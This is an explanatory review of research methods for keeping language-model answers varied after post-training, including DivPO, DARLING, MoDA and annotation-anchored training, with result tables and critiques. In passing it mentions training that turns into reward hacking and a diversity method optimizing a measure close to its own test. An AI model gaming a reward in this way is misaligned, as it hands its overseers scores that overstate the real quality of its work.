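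An answer that no longer appears in any group gets no reward, however much rewards are scaled. d'Aliberti and colleagues deal with this by saving one correct example of each solution when the model first finds it. Their method, Re:Max, keeps training on the saved examples with equal weight, so a solution the model has found once counts as much as one it has found a thousand times. In models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, saving and replaying solutions raised both pass@8 and the chance that two correct answers differ. This method, too, requires a program that can tell when two solutions are the same.

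### Does a different divergence help?

Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, replace the reverse KL penalty in RLVR with forward KL or the related Jensen–Shannon divergence. They aim only to stop the model from losing what it could already do, and forward KL does not even out common and rare correct methods. With forward KL, a rare solution still counts toward the penalty after the trained model has stopped sampling it, which they call a "rehearsal mechanism".

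In their experiments with maths problems and database queries, both pass@1 and pass@k improved, and the models retained more of their performance on other tasks. The method also takes less compute, because it needs only samples from the initial model, not a second model running throughout training. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) also attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL.

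*SAGE* (2026) objects that changing or weakening the penalty often makes training unstable, which leads to reward hacking or a lower pass@1. The objection may not apply equally to every method, because it covers a broad group, including some that remove the penalty altogether. But it conflicts with the gain in pass@1 that Li et al. report, and a developer would have to test both measures before switching.

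### Preferring rare good answers

Developers can also leave the objective alone and change which answers it favours. When they use DPO on a model's own answers, they often pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, select the pairs differently:

1. Sample many answers to a prompt and score each one with a reward model.
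2. Put the answers near the top of the range of scores in one pool and those near the bottom in another.
3. Take the most unusual answer from the top pool and the most typical one from the bottom pool.
4. Use DPO to make the first more likely relative to the second.

DivPO is a method that favors unusual answers. An answer counts as unusual if its words are rare among the samples, if the model gives it a low probability, or if a judge model rates it as unusual. Suppose soup scores 1.01 and curry scores 1. Ordinary selection always prefers soup, but DivPO prefers curry if the model suggests it less often.

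The researchers tested DivPO on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assistant. When they asked it to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job, it used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. After DivPO, the people it invented were up to 30% more varied than the original assistant's and up to 45.6% more varied than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. Their quality was also higher than with DPO. The paper also reports a 74.6% increase in the diversity of stories, with win rates similar to those of standard methods. However, in one of the writing tasks the model supplied only five keywords for a story, which are much easier to vary than a plot.

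*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds variety into the reward for reinforcement learning. Its method, DARLING, samples a group of answers and multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. A small trained model identifies which answers differ in meaning. For example, in a group of six soups, one curry and one chicken pie, each soup differs from only two of the other seven answers, so its reward falls from 1 to 0.29. The curry differs from all seven and keeps its full reward. The pie also differs from all seven, but its quality score is zero, so its reward is zero.

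The researchers trained two Llama assistants on 10,000 requests from real conversations. The win rate in the table is adjusted for answer length and comes from AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4o judge compares a model's answers with another model's. The counts of different answers come from *NoveltyBench*.

| Model | Training | Different answers out of 10 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original assistant | 5.28 | 31.9% |
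| | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| | DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Original assistant | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

GRPO produced the familiar trade-off, making answers better but less varied. DARLING produced better answers than GRPO and more variety than the original assistants. On competition maths, it also scored higher than GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k, with Qwen3 models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. Li and colleagues think the reward for variety makes a model try more approaches during training, some of which turn out to be better.

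The gain in variety is probably somewhat inflated. The model that judged differences between answers during training had learned from the same human labels as the model *NoveltyBench* uses to count those differences, so DARLING was optimizing for something close to the test. One printed example also shows a drawback that the scores do not measure. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says there is no need to explain the choice. The original 70B assistant answers "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it recommends Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it adds several lines of reasons each time.

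DivPO and DARLING can promote only answers that the model still produces. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) avoid this limit by also collecting answers from the base model. The assistant model rewrites these answers, and the researchers filter out unsafe and poor ones before building preference pairs for DPO.

### A switch between one answer and many

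More variety is unwelcome when a question has one right answer. *Forty Shades of Blue*, from September 2026, describes a method called mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA), which lets whoever runs the model decide for each request whether to seek more variety. During training, the model answers every prompt six times, each time with a different system prompt, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they should differ.

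Each answer earns a reward for quality and a bonus for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five. The bonus applies only if the answer passes a quality threshold, which the researchers set for each prompt by scoring five answers from the original model. Penalties discourage superficial ways to be different, such as writing at great length or switching languages. After training, developers can assign a different role to each request to get variety, or leave out the role to get the model's standard behaviour.

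The next table shows results for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning. The researchers measured variety on open-ended requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* collection, with roles, and accuracy on seven general tests, without roles.

| Training | Mean distance | Effective number of answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.13 | 1.8 | 62.9% |
| DARLING | 0.20 | 2.3 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 2.9 | 66.2% |
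| MoDA | 0.48 | 4.4 | 73.2% |

MoDA's diversity was 77% higher than that of the original model with the same role prompts, so training mattered more than the roles alone. On *NoveltyBench* requests, answer quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47 without written reasoning but fell from 4.90 to 3.39 with it. When the task was to propose a future scientific paper, diversity hardly changed and quality fell slightly.

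The gains in accuracy also call for caution, because MoDA may have improved the format of the models' answers more than their reasoning. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 16% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give about 25%. GLM-4-9B's score on school maths problems rose from 22% to 85%. Such low starting scores suggest that the original models often failed to give their answers in the expected format.

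### Keeping the base model's range of subjects

Springer and colleagues begin earlier, in the training of the base model. Their method, annotation-anchored training, works as follows:

1. A language model labels each passage of the training text with short tags, such as its topic, its location and the people in it.
2. The base model trains on the tags followed by the passage, so it learns both which subjects occur and how to write about them.
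3. In SFT, the example answers carry tags too, but the model learns only to write the answer that fits the tags. Training does not correct its choice of tags.
4. When a user makes a request, the model first writes tags and then an answer to match. The user sees only the answer.

If $z$ stands for the tags, the finished model gives an answer the probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

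where $R$, the choice of subject, comes from the base model and $Q$, the way of answering, comes from SFT.

The researchers trained three small models from scratch and, as in their comparison of larger models, measured how evenly eight features of the models' stories were spread. The last column gives the share of the diversity loss from ordinary SFT that the method avoided.

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | With annotations | Loss avoided |
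|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1B | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5B | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Accuracy barely changed. The largest model averaged 62.3% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.4% with ordinary SFT. On GSM8K, it scored 36.4%, compared with 35.4% with ordinary SFT.

The Olmo 3 comparison could not separate the role of SFT data from the number of teacher models and other differences. In another experiment, Springer and colleagues trained models on equally large sets of stories about 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained with ordinary SFT wrote about fewer topics when their training stories covered fewer, but this effect was much weaker in models trained with annotations.

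The drawback is that a developer has to start again from the base model, because adding tags only during SFT produced stories that were not much more varied than with ordinary SFT. The experiments also stopped after SFT, so nobody knows whether preference training or RLVR would later narrow the choice of tags. And models this small write poor stories.

### New subjects, old patterns

Answers that differ in subject can still be alike in other ways. The original Qwen3-8B chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it had to name a well-received book. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

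*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, argues more broadly that researchers have judged diversity-preserving methods by surface measures, such as variety of wording and embedding distance. It examines two deeper patterns in creative writing, a story's emotional arc and its type of opening. Both still collapsed in a model trained to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward.

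The mechanism is plausible. Suppose a reward model slightly favours stories in which a worried character ends up comforted. DARLING would reward a story about a lost fox and one about a nervous astronaut for being different, but both would score higher with a comforting ending. A parent could get a new hero and plot every night and hear the same kind of story each time. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces another pattern, the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories, to preference data rather than base models' training text.

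Apparently no one has replied directly to the criticism, which applies to some methods more than others. DARLING's model for judging difference was trained on labels that did not count a retold plot with new names as new, a stricter standard than embedding distance. Springer and colleagues included narrative structure among their eight features but report the average of all eight, so the structures could have stayed similar while names and locations varied. A developer could extend either method, for example by adding tags for the emotional arc, but would first have to think of every pattern that matters.

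### Use in deployed models

None of these papers names a deployed assistant that uses its method. Researchers at Meta developed DivPO and DARLING, and several of the researchers behind annotation-anchored training work at Apple, so large developers know about the methods and could be using them without saying so. The seven leading models that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested still repeated the same correct solutions, so if the models' makers do use these methods, the methods have not prevented the repetition.

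Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for most of these methods. GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA as a two-line change to the training procedure, and DARLING adds one small model to a process that already samples several answers per prompt. A company would have more reason to worry about how the methods affect models with more than 70 billion parameters, the largest size in these experiments, and whether an assistant trained for variety would still answer consistently where users need it to.
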